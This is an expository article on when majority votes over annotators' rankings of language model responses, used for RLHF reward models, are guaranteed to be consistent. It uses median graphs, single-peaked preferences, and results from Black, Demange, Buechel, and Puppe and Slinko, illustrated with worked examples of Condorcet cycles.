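# Majority votes over model responses: when median graphs guarantee a consistent verdict

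## Annotator comparisons, majority votes and median graphs

A median graph is a network in which, for any three points, exactly one point lies on a shortest route between each pair of them. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision, uses these graphs to describe situations in which majority voting cannot contradict itself. Developers of AI language models face a version of the same problem when they ask many annotators to compare a model's responses to a prompt and have to combine answers that disagree. The natural method is to let the majority decide each pair of responses, but for some sets of annotators the resulting verdicts contradict each other.

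### A majority that contradicts itself

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to take ibuprofen before a long run, and the model produces three responses. Response A is short and direct, B is long and gives doses, and C mostly advises seeing a doctor. Three annotators each rank the responses in a strict order, best first. The first likes directness and ranks them ABC. The second wants detail and ranks them BCA. The third cares about caution and ranks them CAB, with B last because it gives doses. A profile is the list of all the annotators' rankings for a prompt. A majority vote on each pair of responses in this profile goes as follows.

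| Pair | Annotator 1 (ABC) | Annotator 2 (BCA) | Annotator 3 (CAB) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A beats B, 2–1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B beats C, 2–1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C beats A, 2–1 |

In the majority relation, x beats y when more than half of the annotators rank x above y. Here the relation contains a loop, called a majority cycle, even though each annotator's ranking is consistent and none of them made a mistake. This is known as Condorcet's paradox, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician.

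A reward assigns each response a single number r, with higher numbers for better responses. The first two verdicts require r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C), so r(A) > r(C), but the third requires r(C) > r(A). A reward can therefore agree with any two of the verdicts but never with all three, however it is computed. A larger model doesn't change this, and neither do more annotators if they divide in the same proportions. If 300 people split evenly among the three rankings, they produce the same cycle, with each verdict winning by 200 votes to 100.

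### From comparisons to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual training procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model on examples until it follows instructions. They then collect comparisons of its responses and fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Finally, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning so that its responses get higher numbers. In the comparison step, an annotator typically sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one, though some interfaces also allow a tie.

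Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, write in this form:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The right-hand side equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, so the probability depends only on the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1 for A gives about 73%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons.

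No set of Bradley-Terry rewards can reproduce the cycle in the ibuprofen profile. Under the model, the log-odds of preferring A to B are r(A) − r(B), so the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A must add up to zero. The annotators' choices have odds of 2 to 1 at every step, which is about 0.69 in log-odds per step and 2.08 around the loop. Each response wins three of its six comparisons, and the fit depends on total wins, much as the Borda count voting rule does. The best fit therefore gives all three responses the same reward, which looks like indifference even though every annotator had a definite order.

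Reward training also differs from a textbook election, in which voters rank a fixed list of candidates. Dai and Fleisig point out that each annotator sees only a small part of the possible responses, that there is no guarantee about who judges which responses, and that the aim is to score responses nobody has yet seen. A complete ranking from every annotator is therefore an idealisation. It is still the right place to begin, since collecting fewer comparisons makes a contradiction in the majority vote harder to see but does not remove it.

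Human comparisons still feed into training in 2026, though outsiders cannot tell how much. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most model providers depend heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback and disclose little about the process. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks it gives paid workers. AI models can also supply the feedback, as they do in Constitutional AI, a method that *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* attributes to one major provider. Switching to AI judges would not remove the problem, because three models with different instructions about what to value can also return ABC, BCA and CAB, which produce the same majority cycle.

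### What it means for the verdict to be well-defined

A "well-defined" majority verdict could mean any of three things: every pair of responses has a verdict, some response beats every other one in a pairwise vote (a Condorcet winner), or the majority relation is a ranking, with no ties or loops. A Condorcet winner is enough for a developer who only has to pick one response. A reward model that must agree with every verdict needs the full ranking.

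A majority ranking brings the rest with it, because it decides every pair and its top response is a Condorcet winner. The reverse does not hold. In the ibuprofen profile every pair has a verdict and there is no Condorcet winner. Add a fourth response, D, that all three annotators put first, so that the rankings become DABC, DBCA and DCAB. D now beats each of the others 3–0 and is a Condorcet winner, while A, B and C go on beating one another in a circle underneath. Whoever needs only the best response can take D and stop. Whoever is training a reward model cannot, since the comparisons among A, B and C are in the training data as well. (It takes at least four responses for this to happen with an odd number of annotators. With three, once one response has beaten the other two, the remaining pair has a verdict and the ranking is complete.)

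If the rankings are strict, an odd number of annotators rules out ties. For any two responses x and y, either x beats y or y beats x, as Puppe and Slinko (2018) observe in *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property*. Cycles can still occur, as in the earlier example with three annotators.

With an even number of annotators, pairwise votes can tie and give no verdict. Removing the second annotator from the ibuprofen profile leaves ABC and CAB. Both remaining annotators put A above B, so A beats B 2–0. They disagree about A and C and about B and C, so C ties with both of the others. There is no Condorcet winner, because A does not beat C. Demange (2011), in *Majority relation and median representative ordering*, uses a weaker notion under which a winner only has to avoid defeat, so A and C both win.

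The ties here cannot mean "equally good". If C were as good as A and as good as B, then A and B would be equally good, yet both annotators prefer A to B. Ties can also hide a cycle. A third annotator would break both ties, whatever that person's ranking. Five of the six possible rankings produce a majority ranking without a cycle, but the sixth, BCA, brings the cycle back.

Some sets of rankings never produce a majority cycle, however many annotators hold each one. For these sets, Puppe and Slinko show that an odd number of annotators always yields a full majority ranking. An even number guarantees only a strict partial order, meaning that the majority verdicts are consistent but some pairs may be tied, as with ABC and CAB. Demange assumes an odd number of voters throughout for simplicity, and the guarantees from median graphs hold in full only under that assumption.

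### Distance, betweenness and the median

Switching to a different voting rule does not remove the difficulty, because Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, as Demange recalls, shows that every rule has some kind of problem unless it makes one person a dictator. Theorists have therefore also asked which restrictions on people's preferences keep the majority consistent. The early answers, starting with Duncan Black's in 1948, arranged the options on a line. Median graphs allow many more shapes than a line, but any three points still have a middle.

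A graph consists of vertices and of edges that join pairs of vertices, and it is connected when a path leads from any vertex to any other. The distance d(u, v) is the number of edges on a shortest path from u to v. A vertex x lies between u and v when it is on one of those shortest paths, which is the same as saying that

d(u, x) + d(x, v) = d(u, v).

Under this definition, u and v are themselves between u and v. The set of all vertices between u and v is the interval I(u, v), in the notation of *Medians in median graphs and their cube complexes in linear time* (Bénéteau, Chalopin and colleagues, 2019). A median of three vertices u, v and w is a vertex that belongs to I(u, v), I(v, w) and I(u, w). A connected graph is a median graph if every three of its vertices have exactly one median.

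The definition gives a quick check. If m is a median of u, v and w, adding the three distance equations yields

d(u, v) + d(v, w) + d(u, w) = 2 × [d(u, m) + d(v, m) + d(w, m)],

so three vertices whose distances add up to an odd number have no median.

The simplest median graph is a path. For example, five responses form a path if they are ordered by length and each is joined to the next. The median of the first, second and fifth is the second, because it lies between the other two. On a path, the median of three vertices is always one of the three, but in a tree, which is a connected graph without cycles, it can be a fourth vertex. For example, a plain response might be at the centre of a tree with three branches, which end in a technical version, a playful version and a cautious version. The shortest path between any two of these versions runs through the plain response, so the plain response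 is the median of the three.

In a two-dimensional grid, the first coordinate could be a response's length and the second its formality, each from 1 to 5, with an edge between points that differ by one step in one coordinate. The median takes the middle value of each coordinate. For (1, 4), (2, 1) and (5, 3), the middle length is 2 and the middle formality is 3, so the median is (2, 3). It is 2 steps from the first response, 2 from the second and 3 from the third. The distances between the responses are 2 + 2 = 4, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 3 = 5, so the median is on a shortest path between each pair.

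Each response can also be described by three yes/no attributes, namely whether it gives a source, includes a warning and uses a list. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the eight possible combinations are the corners of a cube, and an edge joins two corners that differ in one attribute. Demange works out the median of (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Most of the three lack a source, most have a warning and most use a list, so the median is (0, 1, 1), which differs from all three. The same reasoning works for any number of attributes. A corner lies between two others exactly when it matches them on every attribute where they agree. Among three yes/no values at least two are the same, so the median has to take the majority value of each attribute, and the corner that does so lies between every pair. A median therefore exists and is unique.

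Bénéteau and colleagues show that every median graph can be placed inside a cube of some dimension without changing any distances. Each vertex can therefore be written as a yes/no list, and the median of three vertices is the item-by-item majority of their lists. For the path of five responses, each list has four items, which record whether the response is longer than the first, the second, the third and the fourth. The five lists are 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111. The majority of the first, second and fifth lists is 1000, which is the second response again.

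Combining small median graphs gives larger ones. A grid combines two paths, a cube combines three single edges, and a tree of writing styles could be combined with a yes/no attribute in the same way. *Finite index extensions of treeable equivalence relations are treeable* (2026), a pure mathematics paper, describes median graphs as higher-dimensional generalisations of trees and takes medians in such combinations one coordinate at a time.

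Many graphs are not median graphs. In a triangle, all three distances are 1, they add up to 3, and there is no median. This happens easily, because joining similar responses creates a triangle whenever three of them all resemble one another. In other graphs, three responses can have more than one median. If three responses each have an edge to the same two others, and there are no further edges, then both of those others lie between every pair of the three, so both are medians.

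A ring of six vertices passes the parity check but is not a median graph. Three alternate vertices on the ring are 2 steps from each other, so their median would have to be 1 step from all three, but each vertex has only two neighbours.

If we draw an edge between two rankings of A, B and C whenever swapping two adjacent responses turns one into the other, the six possible rankings form a ring: ABC, BAC, BCA, CBA, CAB, ACB, and back to ABC. The three annotators from the ibuprofen example occupy every second place. Puppe and Slinko use the same three rankings to show that the set of all possible rankings lacks medians once there are three or more responses. They call a ranking intermediate between two others if it agrees with them on every pair on which they agree. A median of the three annotators' rankings must lie between each two of them, so it must put A above B (as ABC and CAB do), B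 above C (as ABC and BCA do) and C above A (as BCA and CAB do). No ranking does all three. In yes/no form, with the questions "A above B?", "B above C?" and "C above A?", the annotators are 110, 011 and 101. Their majority is 111, a corner of the cube that represents the majority cycle and not a ranking.

### Responses or rankings

Bénéteau and colleagues trace median graphs to universal algebra, the general study of operations on sets. One such operation is taking the median of three elements, which Garrett Birkhoff and S. A. Kiss examined in 1947. The name "median graph" dates from the early 1970s. Researchers in several fields arrived at the same graphs independently, and today the graphs also appear in human genetics and the theory of concurrent computing.

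The definition allows the vertices to be any kind of object, and a median is always one of the vertices. The median was a response on the cube of attributes, and it would have been a ranking on the ring if one had existed. Demange draws this distinction for voting in general, contrasting earlier work by Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe, who put the median structure on the alternatives, with an approach that puts it on the characteristics that determine voters' preferences.

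In a response graph, the vertices are the responses. Each annotator has a favourite and, if preferences are single-peaked, likes responses less the further they lie along a shortest path from it. The aim is to find a response near the middle that beats all the others. A ranking graph doesn't require the responses to be arranged, because its vertices are the rankings that annotators may hold. Here the aim is to find a ranking in the middle that matches every majority verdict. A report that the annotations for a prompt "form a median graph" could mean either, and the two claims rest on different conditions and have different consequences. Readers therefore need to know whether the vertices are responses or rankings before they ask whether majority verdicts can form a cycle.

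## Arranging the responses: when a best response is guaranteed

Annotators could rank responses without regard to the response graph, so the graph is relevant to a majority vote only under an assumption about their preferences. An annotator's preferences are single-peaked on a graph if the annotator has a favourite response and prefers y to z whenever y lies on a shortest path from the favourite to z. The annotator can rank two responses that lie in different directions from the favourite in either order. For example, someone whose favourite has medium length must prefer a slightly long response to a very long one, but may rank the very long one above or below a slightly short one.

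When preferences are single-peaked, arranging the responses on a line guarantees a full majority ranking, and arranging them on a tree guarantees a Condorcet winner. Other median graphs guarantee neither, but they narrow the possible winners to one response. All these results assume an odd number of annotators.

### Responses on a line

The guarantee for a line is due to Duncan Black. Suppose four responses to the same prompt are numbered 1 to 4 from shortest to longest. An annotator with single-peaked preferences whose favourite is 3 must prefer 2 to 1 but can place 4 anywhere after 3, which allows the rankings 3214, 3241 and 3421. Counting the other favourites too gives 8 single-peaked rankings out of 24. None of them contains a valley, a response ranked below both a shorter one and a longer one, so only the shortest or longest response can come last. In the ibuprofen profile, A, B and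 C each come last once, so no ordering of the three along a line makes every annotator's preferences single-peaked.

The winner is the middle annotator's favourite when the annotators are sorted by the length of their favourites, from shortest to longest. It beats any shorter response because the middle annotator and everyone after them vote for it, and it beats any longer response because the middle annotator and everyone before them do. Each of these groups makes up more than half of the annotators.

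Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, show how the rest of the majority ranking follows. After the winner is removed, all preferences are still single-peaked on the line of remaining responses, so these also have a winner, which takes second place. Repeating this step fills the lower places. In one of their examples, three annotators rank four responses 1234, 2341 and 3214. Their favourites are 1, 2 and 3, so response 2 wins. Without it the rankings are 134, 341 and 314, with favourites 1, 3 and 3, so response 3 comes second. Of the last two, 1 beats 4 by 2–1. The majority ranking is therefore 2314, which no annotator holds. This can happen because the annotator in the middle can change from one round to the next.

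The absence of valleys also rules out cycles. Suppose that x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, where y lies between the other two on the line. The majority that prefers x to y and the majority that prefers z to x share at least one annotator, who therefore prefers z to x and x to y. This annotator ranks y below the responses on either side of it, so y is a valley, which contradicts the assumption.

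With an even number of annotators, the two middle favourites and every response between them avoid defeat.

### Responses on a tree

Demange (1982), in *Single-peaked orders on a tree*, found that trees guarantee a majority winner without necessarily making the whole majority relation consistent. The proof begins with a walk that starts at any response and keeps moving to a neighbour that beats the current one. The walk can't turn back, and a tree has no rings, so it must stop at some response c that beats all its neighbours.

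Response c also beats responses further away. Let d be one of them, and let x be the first response after c on the path from c to d. The path to c from any response on the other side of the edge between c and x runs through x, so an annotator who prefers c to x must have a favourite on c's side. The path from that favourite to d runs through c, so the annotator also prefers c to d. The majority that prefers c to x therefore prefers c to d.

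A tree does not prevent majority cycles among the responses below the winner. Demange illustrates this with a star, in which three responses, x, y and z, are each joined only to a central response t. In the earlier writing-style example, t could be the plain response and the others the technical, playful and cautious versions. Since t lies between any two of the others, single-peaked preferences only have to rank t first or second. If the annotators' rankings are txyz, tyzx and tzxy, then t is the Condorcet winner and x, y and z form a cycle below it. This is the earlier profile DABC, DBCA and DCAB, with t in place of D and x, y and z in place of A, B and C.

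The argument that worked on the line fails here at its first step. Removing t leaves three responses with no edges between them, and annotators can rank those in any order. The same happens at any response with three or more neighbours, so a line is the only tree that guarantees a full majority ranking, as Elkind and colleagues explain.

The guarantee therefore also depends on which responses the model produces. If it never generates the plain response, or a filter discards it, the same three annotators are left with xyz, yzx and zxy and have no best response. On a line, a developer can discard any response without losing the guarantee.

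### Why other graphs do not guarantee a winner

Buechel (2013), in *Condorcet winners on median spaces*, proves that a connected graph guarantees a Condorcet winner for every single-peaked profile if and only if it is a tree. Any other connected graph contains a ring, and on every ring Buechel constructs three single-peaked rankings that have no Condorcet winner. On a triangle, for example, none of the three responses lies between the other two, so single-peakedness permits every ranking, including the three in the ibuprofen profile.

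A median graph contains no triangles, but it may contain squares, and one square is enough. Suppose the responses differ in length and in whether they include a caveat:

- a is short, without a caveat
- b is short, with a caveat
- c is long, without a caveat
- d is long, with a caveat

An edge joins two responses that differ in one respect, so a and d are opposite corners, as are b and c. Preferences are single-peaked on the square exactly when the corner opposite the favourite is ranked last. The three annotators' rankings in Buechel's example, abcd, bdac and cdab, all meet this condition.

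| Pair | Annotator 1 (abcd) | Annotator 2 (bdac) | Annotator 3 (cdab) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | a | b | a | a beats b, 2–1 |
| a or c | a | a | c | a beats c, 2–1 |
| a or d | a | d | d | d beats a, 2–1 |
| b or c | b | b | c | b beats c, 2–1 |
| b or d | b | b | d | b beats d, 2–1 |
| c or d | c | d | c | c beats d, 2–1 |

Every response loses at least once, and a beats b, b beats d and d beats a.

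Two of the three favourites are short and two have no caveat, so a has the more popular value on each attribute. But the second and third annotators form a majority that prefers d to a, even though d has the less popular value on both. The second wants a short response with a caveat, but would rather accept a long response than lose the caveat. The third wants a long response without a caveat, but would rather accept a caveat than a short response. If either of them had the opposite priority, a would beat d and be the Condorcet winner.

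The square and the line of four responses each permit 8 of the 24 rankings, and the star permits 12. The star is the least restrictive of the three, yet it guarantees a winner and the square does not. Whether a graph guarantees a winner depends on which rankings it excludes, and the number excluded is a poor guide.

Buechel notes that a Condorcet winner can be likely even when it is not guaranteed. If three annotators each picked one of the square's 8 rankings at random, there would be no Condorcet winner in 3 out of 32 cases, or about 9%. If they picked from all 24 rankings, there would be none in 1 out of 9 cases, or about 11%, so single-peakedness on its own helps very little in this small case. Real annotators do not pick at random, and they would be less likely to lack a Condorcet winner if many of them shared a favourite.

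### The median is the only possible winner

A median graph with rings may have no Condorcet winner, but if there is one, the graph and the annotators' favourites are enough to identify it.

Each edge of a median graph divides the responses into those closer to one end and those closer to the other. No response is equally close to both ends, because the two equal distances plus the edge's length of 1 would add up to an odd number, which the parity check rules out. With an odd number of annotators, one side of each edge holds more than half of the favourites. The median response is the one on the majority's side of every edge. On a square or a cube, this means taking the more popular value of each attribute among the favourites, which gives response a in the example above.

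A median graph always has a response on the majority's side of every edge, and this is also the response with the smallest total distance to the favourites. Bénéteau and colleagues show that, among graphs in which no vertex is equally close to both ends of an edge, only median graphs make these two descriptions agree however the favourites are distributed. For instance, if three favourites sit on alternate vertices of a ring of six, no vertex is on the majority's side of every edge.

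Buechel's proof that no other response can win goes as follows. Call the median q, and take any other response x.

1. Let y be the first response after x on a shortest path from x to q. Then q lies on y's side of the edge between x and y.
2. Because q is always on the majority's side, more than half of the annotators have favourites on y's side.
3. From any favourite on y's side, a shortest path to x runs through y. By single-peakedness, each of these annotators prefers y to x.
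4. A majority therefore prefers y to x, so x is not a Condorcet winner.

By the same reasoning, q beats each of its neighbours, because more than half of the favourites lie on q's side of the edge between them. This makes q a local winner, meaning a response that beats all its neighbours. Clearwater, Puppe and Slinko (2015) state in *Generalizing the Single-Crossing Property on Lines and Trees to Intermediate Preferences* that single-peakedness guarantees a Condorcet winner on a tree but only a local winner on a median graph. On the square, a beats its neighbours b and c but loses to d.

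Between neighbours, the majority always prefers the response closer to the median, so these verdicts can never form a cycle. If annotators compare only responses that differ in one respect, the data will look consistent, with the median as the apparent winner. On the square, the contradiction appears only when they compare a, the short response without a caveat, with d, the long response with one. A developer may still have reasons to choose the median in that situation, but it would not be a Condorcet winner.

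Adding a single edge to the graph can change the conclusion. In another of Buechel's examples, an extra edge joins a and d, which creates triangles, so the graph is no longer a median graph. The extra edge allows the first annotator's ranking to be adbc, while the other two are still bdac and cdab. The total distance to the three favourites is 2 from a and 3 from every other response. Yet d is the Condorcet winner, beating a, b and c by 2–1 each. A developer who relied on the rule for median graphs would wrongly expect the winner to be a.

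### Distance-based preferences and the cube

The problem on the square came from annotators who broke a tie between two equally distant responses in the same direction. Distance-based preferences rule this out, because an annotator who has them prefers the response that is fewer steps from their favourite and is indifferent between responses at equal distances. Distance-based preferences are a special case of single-peaked preferences, since a response on the way from the favourite to another response is always closer to the favourite.

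Annotators can now be indifferent, so x beats y when more of them prefer x to y than y to x. On the square with favourites a, b and c, the second and third annotators are indifferent between a and d, because both responses are one step from each of their favourites. The first annotator prefers a, so a beats d by 1–0 and becomes the Condorcet winner.

According to Demange, Bandelt and Barthélemy (1984) proved in *Medians in median graphs* that a median graph always has a Condorcet winner under distance-based preferences exactly when it contains no three-dimensional cube. Lines, trees, squares and two-dimensional grids therefore have this guarantee, but adding a third independent attribute can create a cube and remove it.

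For example, five annotators might have the favourites 000, 000, 110, 101 and 011 in the earlier cube, where a response's three digits record whether it gives a source, includes a warning and uses a list. Each attribute appears in only two of the five favourites, so the median is 000, the response with none of the three. It beats each of its neighbours 3–2 but loses 3–2 to 111, the response with all three.

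| Favourite | Steps to 000 | Steps to 111 | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 (two annotators) | 0 | 3 | 000 |
| 110 | 2 | 1 | 111 |
| 101 | 2 | 1 | 111 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 | 111 |

The median, 000, loses to 111 by 2–3. Three annotators want two additions each, and although they disagree about which two, all of them prefer three additions to none. Only the median could be a Condorcet winner, so there is none. The majority preferences form a cycle in which 000 beats 100, 100 beats 110, 110 beats 111, and 111 beats 000, each by 3–2.

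With an odd number of annotators, this failure can occur only if there are at least five. Goel and Lee (2016) prove in *Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making* that, with distance-based preferences, every group of three has a Condorcet winner exactly when the graph is a median graph. This includes median graphs that contain cubes. A developer who finds a winner for every prompt with three annotators could therefore add two more and find that some prompts no longer have one.

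A three-dimensional cube has eight corners, so a median graph with seven or fewer responses cannot contain one. For larger graphs, *On cube-free median graphs* (Brešar, Klavžar and Škrekovski, 2006) gives a quick test. Any response can serve as the starting point, and the graph contains a cube exactly when some response has three neighbours that are closer to the start than it is.

They also recall a theorem that makes the danger easier to recognise from the attributes. A cube appears only if there are three yes/no attributes and each pair of them occurs in all four combinations. Suppose the model never uses a list without also giving a source. Sources and lists then occur in only three combinations, and with the warning there are six possible responses, which form a two-by-three grid. This removes the cube, but it also removes the response 011, which one of the five annotators wanted.

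### Whether responses and annotators fit the assumptions

The most obvious way to put responses on a line is by length, but preferences over length can have two peaks. Someone who wants either a one-sentence answer or a thorough explanation may like a medium-length response least. A response can also rank low for reasons unrelated to its position. If the second-shortest of four responses contains a factual error and everyone puts it last, every annotator's ranking has a valley there. Dropping the faulty response may be enough to give each ranking a single peak again.

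Yes/no attributes have a different weakness, because the value of one often depends on another. In the ibuprofen example, an annotator might rank a response with both doses and a warning first and a response with neither second, because they think doses without a warning are dangerous and a warning without doses is pointless. This ranking is sensible, but it is not single-peaked on the square of these two attributes, because a single-peaked ranking there must put the response that differs from the favourite in both respects last.

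The set of responses must also contain the median of any three of its members. In the earlier example, 001, 111 and 010 had the median 011. If the model has produced only those three, the responses do not form a median graph with distance measured by those attributes. Developers could generate the missing response. Otherwise, a few samples from a model will have this structure only by luck.

If we look at the rankings first and then search for attributes that make them single-peaked, success means little when there is more than one dimension. Elkind and colleagues consider arrangements in which each dimension is an ordering of the responses, and one response lies between two others if it does so in every ordering. They prove that any rankings of up to 4 responses are single-peaked in some arrangement with two dimensions, and any rankings of up to 16 in some arrangement with three.

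In the ibuprofen profile, for example, the order could be A, C, B by length and B, A, C by caution. No response is in the middle of both orders, so the condition excludes no ranking and the cycle satisfies it. In 2013, Sui and colleagues fitted two-dimensional arrangements to real election data and found some that suited 47–65% of the voters. Elkind and colleagues suggest that the condition's permissiveness may partly explain this finding. An arrangement is more convincing if the developer chooses it before seeing the rankings.

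Distance-based preferences also require annotators with the same favourite to rank all the other responses the same way. Buechel considers this natural when the graph is a map and distance means travel costs, but highly questionable when the graph represents political positions, since two moderates may disagree about whether the far left or the far right is worse. Annotators are more like the moderates, because two people who both prefer a medium-length response can easily disagree about whether a curt one is worse than a rambling one.

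Giving some attributes more weight than others does not solve this if the weights are the same for everyone. In the square example, the second annotator cares more about the caveat than about length, and the third has the opposite priority. If both cared more about the caveat, the third annotator would prefer a to d, and a would win. The guarantee for cube-free graphs thus depends on annotators agreeing about how much each attribute matters, and they are likely to disagree about that.

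For most response graphs, then, the favourites are enough to find the median but not to tell whether it wins. On the square, two annotators who both favour b may rank the responses bdac and badc, so a vote between a and d can depend on which of them takes part. Knowing the result requires the full rankings, which is a reason to ask whether the rankings, instead of the responses, have a median structure.

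## Arranging the annotators' rankings: when a full majority ranking is guaranteed

Even when the responses form a median graph, the majority may have no best response, because annotators who share a favourite can still disagree about everything else. This problem disappears if the annotators' rankings come from a set that itself forms a median graph, where any ranking intermediate between two others also lies between them on the graph. Any odd number of annotators then produces a full majority ranking, which is the ranking at the median. Conversely, every set of rankings that rules out majority cycles is part of a median graph.

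### When three rankings have a median

Since abc and bca agree only in putting b above c, the rankings between them are the three that do this: abc, bac and bca. All six rankings lie between abc and cba, which disagree on every pair. John Kemeny introduced this notion of betweenness in 1959. Another way to find the intermediate rankings is to turn one ranking into the other with as few swaps of adjacent responses as possible. Puppe and Slinko (2025) prove in *Condorcet Domains* that the rankings on these shortest routes are exactly the intermediate ones, because a shortest series of swaps never reverses a pair that both original rankings order the same way.

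Puppe and Slinko show that three rankings have a median exactly when their majority relation has no cycle, and that the median is then the majority ranking. On any pair of responses, at least two of the three annotators agree, and their shared verdict is the majority's. If a median exists, it lies between those two annotators' rankings, so it ranks the pair as they do. The median therefore matches the majority relation on every pair, so the majority relation has no cycle.

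Conversely, suppose the majority relation has no cycle. With three strict rankings, every pair has a majority, so the relation is itself a ranking. Whenever two annotators agree on a pair, they form the majority, so the majority ranking agrees with them. It is therefore intermediate between any two of the three rankings, which makes it their median.

For example, the rankings abcd, cdab and cabd produce the majority ranking cabd, which is also their median. If the third annotator holds bcda instead, the majority prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to a, and there is no median. Suppose a developer runs these comparisons as a knockout tournament in which c meets b first, the winner meets a, and the winner of that round meets d. Then b eliminates c, a eliminates b, and d eliminates a, so d wins even though all three annotators prefer c to d.

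### A refusal and two answers

Suppose a model has produced three responses to a risky-sounding question: a refusal (*a*) and two helpful answers (*b* and *c*). Annotators who think the model should have refused rank *a* first, and those who think it should have answered rank *a* last. The annotators also disagree, separately, about whether *b* or *c* is better, so four rankings are possible.

| Ranking | Refusal | Better answer |
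|---|---|---|
| abc | best | b |
| acb | best | c |
| bca | worst | b |
| cba | worst | c |

An odd number of annotators with these rankings cannot produce a majority cycle. If more than half put the refusal first, it beats both answers, and otherwise it loses to both. In a cycle of three responses, each response beats one of the others and loses to the other, so the refusal cannot be part of a cycle.

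The majority ranking may be one that few annotators hold. If two of five annotators hold abc, two hold cba and one holds bca, then three of the five put a, the refusal, last, and three prefer b to c. The majority ranking is therefore bca, which only one annotator holds.

In the ranking graph, an edge joins two permitted rankings when no other permitted ranking lies between them. For example, abc has an edge to acb, which differs from it only on b and c, and another to bca, because the only ranking between them is bac, which is not permitted. The graph is a square, and rankings joined by an edge differ on exactly one of two questions: whether refusing is best or worst, and which answer is better. The median ranking matches the majority on each question, as the vote does.

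Each of the three responses comes last in at least one of the four rankings, so no arrangement of the responses on a line makes these preferences single-peaked. The guarantee of a full majority ranking comes entirely from how the annotators' rankings differ from one another.

Adding any fifth ranking to the set makes a cycle possible. An annotator could reasonably think that b is a careful answer and c a reckless one, and rank them bac, with the refusal in the middle. If two other annotators hold acb and cba, then a beats c, c beats b and b beats a. The only other ranking with the refusal in the middle, cab, produces a cycle together with abc and bca.

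### The median annotator's ranking

Demange obtains such a guarantee for every median graph by separating the annotators' characteristics from the responses they rank. Each annotator has a type, each type has one ranking of the responses, and the types are the vertices of a median graph. The rankings must be intermediate on this graph, meaning that a type on a shortest path between two others has a ranking intermediate between theirs. If the rankings are also strict, the majority relation of any odd number of annotators equals the ranking of the median type. Like the median response earlier, the median type is the one on the majority's side of every edge.

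The proof considers one pair of responses, x and y. If all types rank the pair the same way, so does the median type. Otherwise, any path in the graph from a type that prefers x to a type that prefers y contains an edge where the preference switches. Let u be the end of this edge that prefers x, and v the end that prefers y.

Any other type w is closer to one end of the edge than to the other, since ties are impossible in a median graph. Suppose w is closer to u, so that u lies on a shortest path from w to v. If w preferred y, as v does, then u would have to prefer y too. But u prefers x, so w must also prefer x. By the same argument, every type closer to v prefers y. The edge therefore separates the types that prefer x from those that prefer y.

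If a majority of annotators prefers x to y, those annotators are all on u's side of the edge. The median type is also on that side, so it prefers x to y. The same holds for every pair of responses, so the majority relation is the median type's ranking. The argument about the edge is a lemma of Demange's. Puppe and Slinko finish the proof as above, while Demange finishes it with a longer argument.

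Demange also states that each pair of responses switches order at only one edge. *Generalizing the Single-Crossing Property on Lines and Trees to Intermediate Preferences* corrects this claim, which is true on trees but can fail on other median graphs. In the refusal example, b and c switch on the edge between abc and acb and again on the edge between bca and cba. The theorem still holds because all the edges where a pair switches divide the types in the same way.

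A cube of rankings does not break the guarantee of a majority ranking, although a cube of responses can leave no Condorcet winner even under distance-based preferences. One example in the same paper has eight rankings of four responses. Suppose a and b are short responses, and c and d are long ones. Each annotator ranks both short responses above both long ones or the reverse, and orders the responses within each pair either way. These three choices are independent, so the eight rankings form a cube.

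Five annotators could hold the rankings abcd, abcd, cdba, dcab and badc. If abcd is at corner 000, these rankings are at 000, 000, 110, 101 and 011, the same positions as the five favourites that produced a cycle on the cube of responses. This time the majority puts the short responses above the long ones, a above b and c above d, each by 3–2, so the majority ranking is abcd. The order of each pair of responses depends on only one of the three choices, so annotators who want different things cannot form a majority together the way they did for the response with all three additions.

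The theorem places no condition on how the responses are arranged. If a filter discards any one response, intermediate rankings remain intermediate when restricted to the other responses, so those responses still have a full majority ranking.

The median type also depends only on who the annotators are. If the same graph of types describes their preferences on another prompt, the same median type's ranking is the majority ranking for that prompt too.

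Demange also shows that if the developer picks the majority's top response, no annotator can get a better result by reporting a false type. Suppose x wins under honest reports and an annotator prefers y. This annotator was not part of the majority that ranked x above y, so that majority remains after the false report, and y still loses to x. Demange adds that the theorem covers votes that include fixed extra rankings, known as phantom voters. A developer with an even number of annotators could therefore add one fixed ranking from the permitted set and again obtain a full majority ranking. That ranking would decide any ties, so the developer should choose it without regard to which response they hope will win.

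### Annotators who would meet the condition

One of Demange's examples puts public facilities on a tree and charges an access price for each. For model responses, the tree could represent styles and the price could be a penalty for flaws. An annotator whose favourite style is t gives a response with style s and penalty p the value

v − p − d(s, t),

where v is a constant. Suppose response x has style s and penalty p, and response y has style s′ and penalty p′. The annotator prefers x when d(s′, t) − d(s, t) is greater than p − p′. As the favourite style moves along the path from s to s′, the left-hand side falls by 2 at every step. A favourite style off the path gives the same difference as the point where its branch joins the path. The annotators who prefer x are therefore all on one side of a single edge, unless someone is exactly indifferent, and the rankings are intermediate.

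This handles the earlier case of a response with a factual error, which single-peaked preferences could not handle. If all annotators penalize the error equally, their rankings remain intermediate, and if they all rank the faulty response last, the majority ranking does too.

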